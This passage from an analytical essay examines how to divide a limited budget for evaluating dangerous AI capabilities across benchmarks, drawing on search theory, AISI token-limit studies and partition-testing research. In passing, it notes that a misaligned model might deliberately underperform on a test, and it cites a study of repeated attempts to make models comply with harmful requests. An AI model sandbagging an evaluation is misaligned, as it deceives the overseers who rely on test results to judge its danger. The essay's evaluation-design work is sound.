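Equal assurance has the best worst case, but it raises the chance of missing the danger that is cheaper to test for from 2.5% to 16%, while lowering the chance of missing the other by four percentage points. Its split moves closer to the one that minimises expected loss as the budget grows, but with a small budget the two are opposed. With $2,000, a planner who minimises expected loss would spend all of it on the automated task, where it has a much larger effect. Equal assurance would still put nine tenths of it into the range, leaving a chance of about 81% of missing each danger.

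Equal assurance also depends heavily on knowing how easy each domain is to test. Suppose two domains have equal weights and are equally easy to test, but the planner thinks one is twice as hard. With four units to spend, equal assurance gives that domain 2.67 units, and the expected loss is 23% above the minimum. A planner who minimises expected loss under the same mistaken belief gives it 2.20 units, and the loss is only 2% above the minimum. That planner takes into account that a harder domain needs more money but also returns less per dollar.

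When harms differ, the worst-case planner equalises the probability of a miss multiplied by its harm across domains. With harms of 10 and 1 and equal ease of testing, the more harmful domain gets 2.30 more units than the other, which matches the best tilt in the earlier example. Planning for the worst case therefore removes the need to estimate how likely each danger is, but still takes into account how serious each would be.

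Worst-case planning makes most sense against an opponent. *Nature plays with dice* (Golany, Kaplan and colleagues, 2009) compares sites that face chance events with sites that an adversary might attack. In its model, the best policy against chance is to concentrate money where it has the greatest effect, while the best policy against an adversary is to spread money to protect the most vulnerable sites. The model leaves out diminishing returns, which would favour some spreading even against chance.

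Equal assurance also appears in the theory of hiding games. *Optimal Pure Strategies for a Discrete Search Game* (2023) considers a hider who picks one of several boxes and a searcher who may look in the right box and still miss. If every look is equally likely to succeed but some boxes take longer to search, an optimal strategy for the searcher is to look once in every box, in a suitably random order, and keep repeating that order. Each box then gets time in proportion to how long a look takes. *Computing Optimal Strategies for a Search Game in Discrete Locations* (2023) adds that a hider prefers boxes where each look is slow and likely to fail.

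A dangerous capability is more like a chance event than a hider in that training mostly determines which abilities a model has, regardless of anyone's evaluation budget. But attackers can search a released model for whatever the testers missed, and a misaligned model might deliberately do badly on a test. For ordinary misuse, expected loss seems the better main guide, with the worst case as a check that no domain is an obvious gap. The case for equal assurance is stronger if someone can see which domains the developer barely tests and target them.

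### What the model leaves out

The exponential formula assumes that a danger appears at a known, constant rate. In 1961, de Guenin warned that this assumption suited many military searches but had definite drawbacks elsewhere. In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025), Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues tested it using repeated attempts by small language models at 128 mathematics problems, and repeated attempts to make leading models comply with 159 harmful requests. For each problem or request, the chance that every attempt failed fell exponentially with the number of attempts. Averaged over many problems or requests, it usually fell much more slowly, as a power law, because a few very hard ones needed many attempts.

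*More Bang for the Buck* (2026) derives the same pattern for a broad class of mixtures of easy and hard problems. For example, if success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the chance that n attempts at a randomly chosen problem all fail is 1/(n + 1), so doubling the attempts only about halves the chance of a miss. The same applies to a planner who faces a single danger but has no idea how often it will appear.

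If the chance of a miss is proportional to 1/x, the best spending on each benchmark is proportional to the square root of its weight. Weights of 10 and 1 then give a split of 76% to 24% at any budget, so a larger budget no longer brings the best split closer to equal. The best tilt cuts the loss by 21% compared with an equal split, about half as much as in the exponential case. But the planner still needs to be right roughly 82% of the time for the full tilt to do better than an equal split.

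Some dangers would go undetected in any number of runs, for example because nobody wrote a suitable task or the tools were too poor. Hong gives a detection formula with a ceiling below 100%. If the tests for the domain with weight 10 can reveal at most half of its dangers, the planner should treat its weight as 5 when dividing money for runs, which reduces the gap from 2.30 to 1.61 units. More runs can't reduce the other half of the harm, so it may be better to spend money on better tests or elicitation than on runs.

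A ceiling causes more trouble for the worst-case rule. Suppose two domains are equally harmful and have a = 1, but tests in one of them can reveal at most half of the dangers. With four units, an equal split leaves a 57% chance of a miss in that domain and 14% in the other. The worst-case rule moves money into the poorly tested domain until both chances are 52%, which lowers the chance of a miss there by five points but raises it by 38 points in the other domain.

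The model also treats each domain as a single danger, although abilities come in degrees. In one scenario from Bova and colleagues, evenly spread tests had just under a 10% chance of missing that an AI model had crossed the threshold. The chance rose to 40% when tests were sparse just above the threshold. A planner could therefore give a domain the right total budget and still miss the danger by testing the wrong levels of difficulty.

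The formula leaves out false alarms, as do Bova and colleagues. If a danger is present in 1% of models, and a test detects it 86% of the time but also flags 5% of safe models, only about one alarm in seven is real. Experts then have to work out which alarms matter. The U.S. Coast Guard similarly distinguishes detecting an object from recognising it as the one rescuers are looking for. A planner who spends the whole budget on runs may have no money left to pay experts to interpret the results.

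Developers don't always treat a test that finds no danger as permission to release a model. OpenAI strengthened its testing of Astra's safeguards because it could not rule out a Critical cyber ability. If a developer assumes danger until tests rule it out, too little testing leads to unnecessary safeguards more often than to missed dangers. The budget weights should therefore reflect the burden of unnecessary safeguards as well as the harm from misuse, and a domain where the developer will add safeguards anyway may need few tests.

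The planner can also learn about one domain from tests in another, since skill at long software tasks is relevant to both cyberattack and self-improvement. The formula ignores this, so it undervalues tests whose results apply widely. It also assumes that the planner fixes the whole split in advance and that the first dollar in a domain achieves the most. The second assumption is wrong for tests that reveal nothing below a minimum level of spending.

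## What is lost when each benchmark gets too small a share?

Some tests are informative only above a minimum budget. In a long agent task, a model can run out of tokens well before the end, and that failure looks the same as a lack of ability. AISI's *More compute, more capability* describes the institute's efforts to define minimum informative budgets, below which a failed test reveals little about what a model can do. An equal split across many benchmarks can leave every long test below its minimum, in which case the planner learns almost nothing from the money spent on those tests.

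### What AISI found by raising the limits

Evaluators usually stop a model after a set number of tokens, turns or minutes. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) tested what models can do when these limits are raised. The team, mostly at AISI, gave each of six models from Anthropic and OpenAI ten attempts at every task in five benchmarks. In half of the attempts, the model was told whether each answer it submitted was right. When an attempt exceeded the model's context window, the model summarised the earlier part and continued.

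| Benchmark | Subject | Usual limit per attempt (tokens) | Raised limit | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | Medical conversations | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert questions in many fields | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points |
| FrontierMath | Advanced mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points |
| Terminal-Bench | Command-line tasks | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points |
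| SWE-Bench Pro | Software engineering | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points |

All six models levelled off on HealthBench within its usual budget. Scores on the two software benchmarks rose little because their usual limits are already high. AISI reports that going from one million to ten million tokens raised performance on them by about 25%. The FrontierMath figure is based on only 12 tasks and varied widely between models.

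HealthBench and Humanity's Last Exam both pose questions that the model answers without tools, so a planner cannot tell from a test's format whether it needs a large budget. With extra tokens, models gained 8.3 points on Humanity's Last Exam without being told whether their answers were right, although AISI thinks extra tokens help most where a model can check its own work, such as by running code or trying an exploit.

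The study also drew on AISI's existing results from 71 narrow cyber tasks, each a self-contained exercise in breaking into a system, with up to 50 million tokens per attempt. All ten models tested were still improving at that limit. Models needed at least 10 million tokens to solve about 8% of these tasks. The Last Ones would take a human expert about 20 hours, and no model finished it with fewer than 30 million tokens. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* warns that a model with a 5% success rate at 2 million tokens might reach 30% at 50 million, which could be enough to cross a capability threshold.

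A tight token limit also makes models appear to improve more slowly. AISI estimates the length of cyber task that a model can complete 80% of the time. For the leading models, this is roughly 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens per task and 14 hours with 50 million. The 14-hour figure is an extrapolation, because the longest task in the suite is 12 hours, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* Among models released over the previous year, the trend was about 60% steeper at the higher limit. A difference of that size would shorten AISI's February estimate of the doubling time at the lower limit from 4.7 months to about 2.9 months. A planner who forecasts from underfunded tests may therefore underestimate both what models can do now and how fast they are improving.

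### The minimum depends on the task and the model

Longer tasks need more tokens. For 211 software tasks and 78 cyber tasks, AISI compared the fewest tokens any model had needed to succeed with the time a skilled person would take. Tokens grew in proportion to human time raised to a power of roughly 0.7 to 1, so a task that takes a person ten times as long needs roughly five to ten times as many tokens. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) finds a power of 0.64 for GPT-5.4 on mathematical programming puzzles, but counts only the puzzles the model solved at least half the time. If every task has the same token limit, models will therefore run out of tokens on the longest tasks first.

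Newer models make better use of long attempts, so a limit that was harmless for an older model can hide much of a newer one's ability. They also often need fewer tokens for the same task. Claude Mythos Preview completed all six narrow tasks that take a person eight hours or more, succeeding on every attempt within 2.5 million tokens. Irregular found that successful runs cost substantially less with GPT-6 Astra than with GPT-5.6 Sol, assuming the same price per token. The latest models may need fewer than the 30 million tokens that The Last Ones once required.

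AISI finds the minimum by raising the limit until the model stops solving new tasks. How attempts end is another clue. When McFadyen and colleagues ran attempts without feedback, they stopped every HealthBench attempt because the model was repeating itself, but about a third of the Terminal-Bench attempts ended because the tokens ran out. A failure caused by running out of tokens is much weaker evidence that the model cannot do the task.

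AISI keeps the 2.5 million limit for comparing models over time because, without it, the best models succeed so often on the narrow tasks that AISI cannot estimate their time horizons. A low limit is therefore useful for tracking progress, but a planner who wants to rule out a danger needs a higher one.

### Why identical tests may need unequal shares

The search model assumes that the first dollar spent on a test achieves the most. Suppose instead that a run needs at least m tokens to have any chance of revealing the danger, and that a run of m tokens reveals it with probability p. A budget of x tokens then allows n runs, where n is x/m rounded down, and the chance that they all miss the danger is (1 − p)ⁿ. If x is less than m, n is zero and the chance of a miss is 100%.

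If two equally important tests each need 30 million tokens and the budget is 40 million, giving the whole budget to either test allows one full run. An equal split gives each test 20 million tokens, which is too few to find anything.

This undermines one of the best arguments for the 1/N rule. An investor with exchangeable beliefs should split money equally because the average of two equally good portfolios is at least as good as either one. When each test requires a minimum budget m, the average of two equally good plans can be worse than both. So a planner with no reason to prefer one test to another may still do badly by splitting the budget equally. If N such tests share a budget B, an equal split is useful only when N is at most B/m.

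Frazier and Powell (2010), in *Paradoxes in learning and the marginal value of information*, also find that when someone must choose the best of many options that initially look identical, it is often better to ignore some than to measure all of them equally. Returns diminish once each option has had enough measurements. However, someone looking for the best option can do without a few good ones, while a planner who ignores a benchmark may miss a danger that no other test would reveal. The result is therefore a better reason to drop one of several similar cyber tests than to stop testing biology.

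McFadyen and colleagues compared one long attempt at a task with ten attempts that shared the same number of tokens. The ten attempts did better only once the total reached about 23,000 tokens on HealthBench, 219,000 on Humanity's Last Exam, 5 to 10 million on Terminal-Bench, and 23 to 30 million on SWE-Bench Pro. The experiment divided tokens among attempts at the same task, not among benchmarks, but in both cases each share has to be large enough for the model to make progress.

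Returns still diminish across a large set of tasks of mixed length. AISI found that success on its cyber tasks rose by about the same amount each time the token limit doubled. If a model went from 5% at 2 million tokens to 30% at 50 million, each doubling would add a little over five points, and the last doubling would use more than 12 times as many extra tokens as the first. The average rises smoothly because the model can complete a few more tasks at each higher limit. But a planner worried about severe harm cares more about an eight-hour break-in than a ten-minute exercise, so the successes that need the most tokens may also be the most important.

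### A minimum set by the decision

Even a test that works at any budget can have a minimum useful budget if a little evidence would not change what the developer does. The economists Radner and Stiglitz pointed out in 1984 that the first small amount of information may be worth nothing for this reason, as *Call the Dentist! A (Con-)Cavity in the Value of Information* (2024) explains. Their result assumed a finite number of possible situations and signals, and *Another look at the Radner-Stiglitz nonconcavity in the value of information* gives conditions under which it holds more generally.

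Suppose a developer thinks there is a 20% chance that a model has a dangerous ability and will add safeguards unless that chance falls below 5%. If the model has the ability, each run has a 30% chance of revealing it. The developer's estimate falls to 15% after one run that doesn't reveal it, 5.7% after four, and 4% after five. Four runs cannot change the decision, because four failures leave the estimate above 5% and a success confirms the plan to add safeguards. If five domains were all in this position, one run in each would change no decisions, while five runs in one domain might change the decision there.

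Minimums of this kind are a problem mainly for developers who assume a model is dangerous until tests rule that out. If a developer would instead release the model without safeguards unless a test showed it was dangerous, the first run would be the most valuable and each later run would add less.

### Three hundred million tokens over 30 benchmarks

Suppose a planner splits 300 million tokens equally over 30 benchmarks. Each benchmark gets 10 million, a third of the fewest tokens any model needed to finish The Last Ones. An equal share can fall even further short for benchmarks with many tasks. The table shows this for one attempt at each task in the benchmark versions that McFadyen and colleagues used.

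| Benchmark | Tasks | Tokens per task from a 10 million share | Usual limit or known minimum per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 100 | 100,000 | 16,000 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 100 | 100,000 | 64,000 |
| FrontierMath | 12 | 833,000 | 1 million |
| Terminal-Bench | 86 | 116,000 | 0.9 to 7.3 million |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 100 | 100,000 | 0.5 to 16 million |
| AISI's narrow cyber tasks | 71 | 141,000 | 2.5 million |
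| The Last Ones | 1 | 10 million | 30 million |

The same share is six times what HealthBench needs and about an eighteenth of what AISI's narrow tasks need, even at the low limit.

The planner could fund fewer long tests. Keeping ten benchmarks would give each 30 million tokens, which is barely enough for one success on The Last Ones and only about 420,000 for each narrow cyber task. GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in three of ten attempts, with up to 100 million tokens allowed for each. A single attempt with a similar model would miss the ability 70% of the time, while three attempts would still miss it 34% of the time and could use the whole budget.

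For benchmarks with many tasks, the planner could instead run fewer tasks. Ten million tokens would cover four of AISI's narrow tasks at 2.5 million each. Four tasks chosen at random are a very small sample, but more informative than 71 attempts cut off almost immediately.

Rotation would keep every benchmark in use by running ten on each new model and returning to the same ten three releases later. A developer that releases a model every 11 weeks would then run each benchmark every 33 weeks. If time horizons on software tasks kept doubling about every 3.6 months, METR's November 2026 figure, they would grow a little more than fourfold between tests. Rotation is therefore risky for cyberattack and self-improvement, and safer for abilities that change slowly.

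Often the best solution is a larger token budget. At the price AISI paid for Claude Opus 4.6, 300 million tokens cost about $255, so giving all 30 benchmarks 100 million each would cost about $2,550. AISI's average cyber run, with a limit of 50 million tokens, cost around $10, and the most expensive cost less than $60. Five attempts at all 71 narrow tasks would cost roughly $3,600, far less than a trial of human novices. The minimum is harder to meet when each attempt takes many hours of the testing window, or when a long task needs billions of tokens.

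AISI suggests choosing a token limit using Irregular's measure of cost per success, which is the cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. This cost is high when the limit is too low for most attempts to finish. It falls as the limit rises, then rises again as failed attempts use more tokens. The lowest point is a good estimate of what an attacker would have to pay. It is less reliable for ruling out an ability, because some tasks may need more tokens than the limit at that point allows.

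### Weak testing above a threshold

Missing the hardest tests matters because they show how dangerous a model has become. Bova and colleagues place dangers on a single scale of severity, from 0 to 10 in their examples. Their test sensitivity r(y) measures how readily an evaluation detects that a model has reached severity y. Evaluators estimate how dangerous a model is from the highest severity level at which it passes a test.

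If the threshold is at level T and the model has really reached level Y, the chance of missing the crossing is

exp(−∫ r(y) dy), with the integral running from T to Y.

Only tests whose difficulty lies between the threshold and the model's true ability can show that the model has crossed the threshold. Passing an easier test does not show this, and the model fails any test beyond its ability.

The formula shows why sparse testing raised the chance of a miss from just under 10% to about 40% in their simulations. The threshold is at 5, and the model eventually reaches 10. With a sensitivity of about 0.5 at every level, the integral is 2.5. In the sparser case, sensitivity drops to 0.1 above level 6, and the integral falls to 0.9. If the threshold lies in the poorly tested range, the chance of a miss exceeds 80%, and more testing at lower levels does not reduce it.

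The poorly tested scale has a total sensitivity of 3.4, most of it at or below level 6. If evaluators could spread that total evenly over all ten levels, the chance of a miss would be about 18% instead of 41%. This would probably cost more, because tests at the severe levels tend to be longer, so equal spending per level would still leave the top of the scale less well covered.

Bova and colleagues advise evaluators to balance tests near the current frontier with harder ones. Evaluators who test only near the frontier may underestimate one model, use that estimate to predict how dangerous the next will be, and so underestimate each new model by more. If they test only around a distant threshold, they cannot see a model approaching it. After years of models failing those tests, they might even cut the budget just before they need it.

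The numbers in these simulations are illustrative, and Bova and colleagues say their assumptions are unlikely to hold in practice. Real dangers do not fit on one scale. But AISI's findings give a concrete reason why sensitivity might drop at the top of the scale. A fixed token limit has little effect on short tasks but can make long ones impossible, so an evaluation may include tests for severe abilities and still have almost no chance of detecting them.

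### Is it better to drop the hardest tasks?

A planner who cannot afford every task could drop the hardest ones first. *On Forecasting Lags in AI Risk Evaluation* (Bova, 2025) simulates this choice with METR's data on tasks and models. The simulated models improve every three months from 2025 to 2030, and their time horizons double about every seven months. A complete evaluation covers tasks that the current model solves between 10% and 90% of the time.

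The cost of running a task roughly doubles each time the human time for it doubles, so the longest tasks take most of the money. If each doubling of task length contains the same number of tasks, half the budget pays for nearly all tasks up to half the maximum length, and a tenth of the budget covers tasks up to about a tenth of the maximum.

Bova compared two ways of deciding whether a model had crossed a threshold of 2²⁰ seconds of human work, or about 12 days without breaks. The first, a weighted score, adds up the success rates at each level of difficulty and gives harder levels more weight. The second, a logistic estimate, fits an S-shaped curve to success rates at different task lengths and finds the length at which the model would succeed half the time.

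The weighted score detected the crossing late unless the budget was nearly full, and as the budget shrank, it more often missed the crossing entirely. Without the hardest tasks, even a very able model cannot earn the points it needs. The logistic estimate worked well even with large cuts, because the shape of the curve on easier tasks indicates roughly where it will fall to 50%.

The logistic estimate would probably do worse on real models than this result suggests. The simulated models all follow the same kind of curve that the method fits, with the same slope, whereas Bova notes that the slopes in METR's data vary considerably. Real success rates may also fall suddenly at task lengths that nobody has tested.

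The logistic method also does not solve the problem of low token limits. AISI used a logistic fit for its cyber horizons, and the leading models' horizon still rose from about 2 hours to 14 when the limit went from 2.5 million tokens to 50 million. The curve can estimate performance on a task the evaluator leaves out, but if the evaluator runs the task with too few tokens, the failure counts as evidence that the model lacks the ability. So a planner who cannot fund the longest tasks properly should usually leave them out and report the omission. The drawback is losing any chance to see the model succeed at one, which would be much stronger evidence than an extrapolated curve.

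### Does expert work have a minimum too?

Elicitation may need a minimum amount of expert time before it achieves anything. The available evidence shows that it can make a sudden difference, but nobody appears to have published a curve relating hours of elicitation to measured ability. Bova lists measuring this relationship as future research.

One example comes from ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games whose rules a model has to work out. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 62.7% in one setup at maximum reasoning effort, which cost $26,098, and 98.6% in another setup, which cost $17,332. R&D World attributes the higher scores to an OpenAI adapter that preserves the model's hidden reasoning between calls. With the adapter, Astra scored 96.7% even at the lowest effort setting. More reasoning could not make up for the missing adapter, and an evaluator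 with a half-finished one would probably have seen little of the improvement.

Extra computation may be useless until someone has prepared the task well. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) varied both the time allowed and the information given to AI agents on a problem in estimating redshift, a measure of how much light from distant objects has stretched. Without information about the task, agents scored worse with a long budget than with a short one, apparently because they spent the extra time pursuing a wrong approach. With an intermediate amount of information, more time improved their scores. With the fullest instructions, every run matched the reference score regardless of the time allowed. This is only one task, but it suggests that planners should not pay for more runs until someone has checked that the setup gives the model a fair chance.

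Evaluators have sometimes suspected that their own work fell below the minimum. Bova and colleagues describe METR's tests of an OpenAI o1 model. METR had far fewer resources for these tests than the level described as conservative in its example protocol. It expected the results to underestimate the model, partly because it had little time to improve the tools around it. This warning is useful, but a planner cannot tell from it whether another week would have raised the scores slightly or doubled them.

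Unlike tokens, expert work can be shared across tests. McFadyen and colleagues used the same basic agent setup for five benchmarks, including the summaries that let a model continue past the limit of its working memory. A planner who gave each of 30 benchmarks one day of a specialist's time might get 30 unfinished tools. It may be better to spend the first few weeks on a common setup and the rest on domains that need their own tools, such as cyberattack.

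## Does the answer depend on how the list of benchmarks is drawn up?

Under an equal split by benchmark, whoever draws up the list also decides each domain's share of the budget. If 12 of the planner's 30 benchmarks concern cyberattack, that domain gets 1,200 of the 3,000 runs, or 40%. An equal split among the six domains would give it 500, or about 17%.

A domain may have many benchmarks only because tests there are easy to build and score. A computer can check whether a model has broken into a server, but a person in a laboratory has to check whether a novice has grown a virus. Published scores show a similar pattern. Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, collected 2,604 scores of 84 leading models on 133 benchmarks, and most were in mathematics, coding, agent tasks and general knowledge.

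Splitting the budget by domain reduces this problem but does not remove it, because someone still has to draw up the list of domains. Cyber would get a third under OpenAI's three categories and a quarter under the four risks in the EU's code. If the planner with six domains divided cyber into two, finding software flaws and attacking networks, cyber's total share would rise from 17% to 29%.

### Do people correct for the grouping?

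Psychologists have found that people often give the same options different shares when the options are grouped differently, an effect they call partition dependence. A careful planner could avoid this by noticing that the list is arbitrary and adjusting for it.

Benartzi and Thaler (2001), in *Naive Diversification Strategies in Defined Contribution Saving Plans*, found an early example among pension savers. Some divide their contributions evenly across whatever funds their plan offers, so the proportion they hold in shares depends on how many share funds it offers. With one share fund and one bond fund, such a saver holds half in shares. If the employer adds a second, nearly identical share fund, the saver holds two thirds.

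Fox, Ratner and Lieb (2005), in *How subjective grouping of options influences choice and allocation*, asked people to divide a hypothetical donation among one international charity fund and four local ones. The international fund got 21% on average when the five funds appeared as a single list, and 55% when the four local funds appeared under one "local" heading. Equal splits would have given it 20% and 50%, so people came close to the 1/N rule in both cases, with N equal to five in the first and two in the second.

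Xing, Williams and colleagues (2020), in *Partition dependence in financial aid distribution to income categories*, repeated another of these experiments at a university where student aid was a subject of protest. They asked 121 people, mostly undergraduates, how to divide the aid budget among six income brackets. One group saw five brackets below $75,000 and one above, and gave 94.7% of the money to families below that line. The other group saw one bracket below and five above, and gave those families 49.4%. Splitting the money equally among the brackets would have given them 83% and 17%, respectively. The participants wanted to help poorer families, but the choice of brackets still changed those families' share by 45 percentage points, about two thirds of the change an equal split would have produced.

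In a second experiment, Xing and colleagues showed participants both sets of brackets and had them pick one using the last digit of their student number. The grouping still had a clear effect. So warning a planner that a list of benchmarks is arbitrary may not remove its effect.

Zax, Bass and colleagues found no clear sign of the effect in three experiments with 300 people choosing sweets from bowls, although an earlier study had found it. Fox and colleagues found a weaker effect among people with relevant experience or strong preferences. Evaluation planners usually have both, so they are probably less susceptible than students.

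Experience does not seem to remove this effect completely, though. Bardolet, Fox and Lovallo (2011), in *Corporate Capital Allocation*, used company records to show that firms with several divisions spread capital too evenly among them. To exclude office politics, the usual explanation, they also asked experienced managers to divide capital within an imaginary firm, where nobody had a division to protect. The managers' answers still changed with the way the firm was divided up. However, Bardolet, Brown and Lovallo (2017), in *The Effects of Relative Size, Profitability, and Growth on Corporate Capital Allocations*, later found that firms favour their largest divisions as well as their smallest.

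Even splits can also be deliberate. *The Economics of Capital Allocation in Firms*, a survey of finance chiefs, explains them as a way to keep internal communication credible. An evaluation planner might split evenly for a similar reason, because teams with a guaranteed share have less to gain from exaggerating their domain's danger. But if the guarantee is a fixed sum per benchmark, each team can get more money by adding benchmarks.

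A long list can also mislead someone who is not dividing a budget. In *Partitioning Menus to Nudge Single-item Choice*, Tannenbaum, Fox and Goldstein had 299 people each pick one item from menus of six, with three items listed separately and three grouped in a single entry. People were 36 percentage points more likely to choose from a category when its items were listed separately. Further experiments suggested that people took the separate listing as a hint about what others usually choose. Someone who sees 12 cyber benchmarks in a plan could likewise infer that experts consider cyber the greatest danger.

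Replacing the 1/N rule with risk weights reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. According to *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis*, people who estimate probabilities lean towards giving every listed event the same chance. Experts will therefore probably give cyberattack a higher total probability if it is listed as two domains instead of one.

### Why duplicates weaken the case for 1/N

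The best theoretical argument for an equal split applies when beliefs about the options are exchangeable, meaning that swapping the options' names would not change them. Near-duplicates break this condition. Suppose a list contains two almost identical tests of network attack and one test of virology. The planner may have no idea which of the three a model will pass, but still know that the two network attack results will agree. Swapping the names of one of those tests and the virology test would change that belief. The argument still supports an equal split between the two kinds of test, but not among the three tests.

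Investors have the same problem. If an investor splits money equally among three assets with equal variance, two of them perfectly correlated and the third independent, two thirds of the money goes into what is effectively one asset. The portfolio's variance is then 11% higher than if half the money were in the correlated pair and half in the third asset.

Correlation between two tests partly helps an evaluation planner, because a result on one also gives information about the other. The loss comes from funding both tests as if they measured separate dangers. Suppose, in the exponential search model, that cyber and virology are equally important and equally easy to test, and that two of the three tests cover cyber. Splitting three units of budget equally across the tests puts two units into cyber and one into virology, and the expected loss is 13% higher than with 1.5 units on each danger.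 With a budget of six units, the equal split across tests gives an expected loss 54% higher than three units on each danger.

Benchmarks are seldom exact duplicates. If two benchmarks have a correlation of r across models, a straight-line prediction of one from the other leaves a fraction 1 − r² of the variance unexplained. The typical error, as a share of the standard deviation across models, is the square root of that fraction. At r = 0.95, only about 10% of the variance is unexplained, but the typical error is 31% of the standard deviation. At r = 0.9, the typical error is 44%.

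The planner also has to estimate the correlation, r, from few models. If two benchmarks show a correlation of 0.9 across ten models, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.62 to 0.98. If the true correlation is 0.62, scores on one benchmark explain less than 40% of the variance in scores on the other, and the planner would be wrong to treat them as the same test.

### How well do a few benchmarks predict the rest?

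Researchers have recently tried to save money by running a few benchmarks and predicting the other scores. *Submodular Benchmark Selection* (Smola, 2026) measured how much benchmark scores overlap. In a table of 5,452 language models on the 57 subjects of a knowledge test, two underlying factors account for 90% of the variance. In a more varied table of 118 models and 114 benchmarks from nine leaderboards, it takes eight factors to reach 90%. A model that does well at college chemistry tends to do well at high-school chemistry, but benchmarks from different fields overlap less.

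Zeng and Papailiopoulos conclude that two factors are enough to describe the scores in their table of leading models. The first is general capability, and the second separates kinds of task, such as coding from competition mathematics. Only 23% of the table is filled, so they looked for smaller tables with no gaps. The one with the most benchmarks has 13 benchmarks and six models, and two factors explain 96% of its variance. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because six models can differ in at most five independent ways once each benchmark's average is removed. They found better evidence by hiding scores and predicting them, where two factors gave smaller errors than any other number of factors.

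Their method, BenchPress, fills the gaps using each model's general level, each benchmark's difficulty and the two factors. The table gives its median error on scores that mostly run from 0 to 100.

| What the method knows about a model | Median error (points) |
|---|---|
| A random half of its published scores | 4.6 |
| Five benchmarks picked to represent the rest | 3.9 |
| Five cheap benchmarks picked to represent the rest | 4.6 |
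| One score, for a model newer than all the others in the data | 9.2 |
| Five scores, for such a model | 4.8 |
| Ten scores, for such a model | 2.6 |

Every row except the first counts the scores given to the method as predictions with zero error, which makes the typical error look smaller. Suppose a new model has 25 published scores and the method is given ten of them. The median of the 25 errors is then only the third smallest of the 15 actual prediction errors. Part of the improvement from 4.8 to 2.6 points therefore comes from this way of counting. Zeng and Papailiopoulos also chose their representative benchmarks using the same table on which they judged them, and they warn against treating those errors as a forecast for other data.

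The first row is the most useful. An error of 4.6 points is similar to the effect of changing the testing software, which they say shifts a single model's score by more than five points in some cases. That is probably good enough for routine comparisons between models. When two models' true scores on a benchmark differed by at least five points, the predictions ranked them correctly 92% of the time.

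### Would this work for dangerous capabilities?

A planner can't rule out a danger just because the typical prediction error is small. If errors followed a normal distribution with a median size of 4.6 points, a model with a predicted score ten points below a threshold would still have a 7% chance of being above it. Zeng and Papailiopoulos report that the real errors have heavy tails, with a few very large misses, so models predicted to score further below the threshold are more likely to be above it than they would be under a normal distribution.

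Their table also contains few tests of dangerous ability, and those do not look like the easiest to predict. A benchmark called "Safety", which may not measure dangerous ability at all, is among the five least tied to general capability. CyberGym, a cyber benchmark, is at one extreme of the second factor, so predicting a model's score on it requires knowing the model's particular strengths as well as its overall level. On one outside biology benchmark, ranking by general capability would have wrongly put GPT-6 Astra above GPT-5.6 Sol.

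Sudden jumps are a worse problem. Suppose every model so far has scored zero on a hard cyber range. Because the scores do not vary, their correlation with scores on any other benchmark is undefined, and a method trained on them gives no basis for predicting anything but zero for the next model. Such a method would have missed the Astra models' success on Zero Energy. Prediction is therefore least reliable on the tests a planner most needs to detect new dangers.

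If five biology question sets nearly always agree, running only one or two of them leaves more money for the tests that nothing else predicts. Smola's work shows that which tests to run depends on the goal. In one of his examples, a list has three near-duplicate chemistry tests, two other tests, a test that averages those two, and an outlier unrelated to the rest. A method designed to predict as many scores as possible picks a chemistry test and then the average. It leaves out the outlier, which doesn't help predict any other score. A planner looking for dangers has a reason to run the outlier because no other test predicts its result, provided that it measures a serious harm.

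This kind of selection also depends on the list. Smola's measure adds up how well the chosen benchmarks predict each benchmark on the list, giving each one equal weight. If the list has 12 cyber benchmarks and two on nuclear weapons, good predictions in cyber together count six times as much as good predictions on nuclear weapons. The planner would need to give each domain a weight before choosing benchmarks, which the selection method had seemed to make unnecessary.

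### What software testers found

Software engineers studied a similar problem in the 1990s. A program accepts a huge number of possible inputs, some of which make it fail. In partition testing, the tester divides the inputs into subdomains and runs some tests from each. In random testing, the tester draws from all the inputs at once. If subdomain i has a failure rate θ_i and gets n_i tests, partition testing finds at least one failure with probability

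1 − (1 − θ₁)^n₁ (1 − θ₂)^n₂ … (1 − θ_k)^n_k.

Weyuker and Jeng (1991), in *Analyzing Partition Testing Strategies*, showed that partition testing can be better or worse than random testing, depending on where the failures are. When the subdomains are the same size and get the same number of tests, partition testing is never worse. Chen and Yu (1994), in *On the Relationship Between Partition and Random Testing*, extended this to subdomains of any size, if each gets tests in proportion to its size.

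With proportional shares, the chance that one test misses is in effect a weighted geometric mean of the subdomains' chances of a miss, whereas with random testing it is the weighted arithmetic mean of those chances. The geometric mean is never larger than the arithmetic mean, so proportional shares are never more likely to miss than random testing.

Suppose a program has 1,000 inputs, divided into subdomains of 900 and 100, and 20 of the inputs cause failures. The tester can run 100 tests. The table shows the chance of finding at least one failure.

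| Location of the 20 failing inputs | Random testing | 50 tests in each subdomain | 90 and 10 tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| All in the large subdomain | 86.7% | 67.5% | 86.8% |
| All in the small subdomain | 86.7% | over 99.9% | 89.3% |

The equal split is risky because it gives a small subdomain more tests than its size warrants, while the proportional split is safe but gains little. An evaluation planner can't easily use the proportional split, because domains of danger have no natural size. There is no count of all the ways to misuse a model, and the number of benchmarks is a poor substitute. A planner who splits runs equally across benchmarks is in effect sampling each domain in proportion to how many benchmarks it has.

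*Partition Testing vs. Random Testing* (Gutjahr, 1999) considers testers who do not know the failure rates. If the rates are independent and have the same expected value, running the same number of tests in each of k subdomains is at least as likely to find a failure as random testing, and can be up to k times as likely. For example, suppose there are ten subdomains, one of which holds nearly all the inputs, and each has a 1% chance of failing on every input. Ten random tests will nearly all land in the large subdomain, so they have about a 1% chance of finding a failure. Running one test in each subdomain gives a 9.6% chance.

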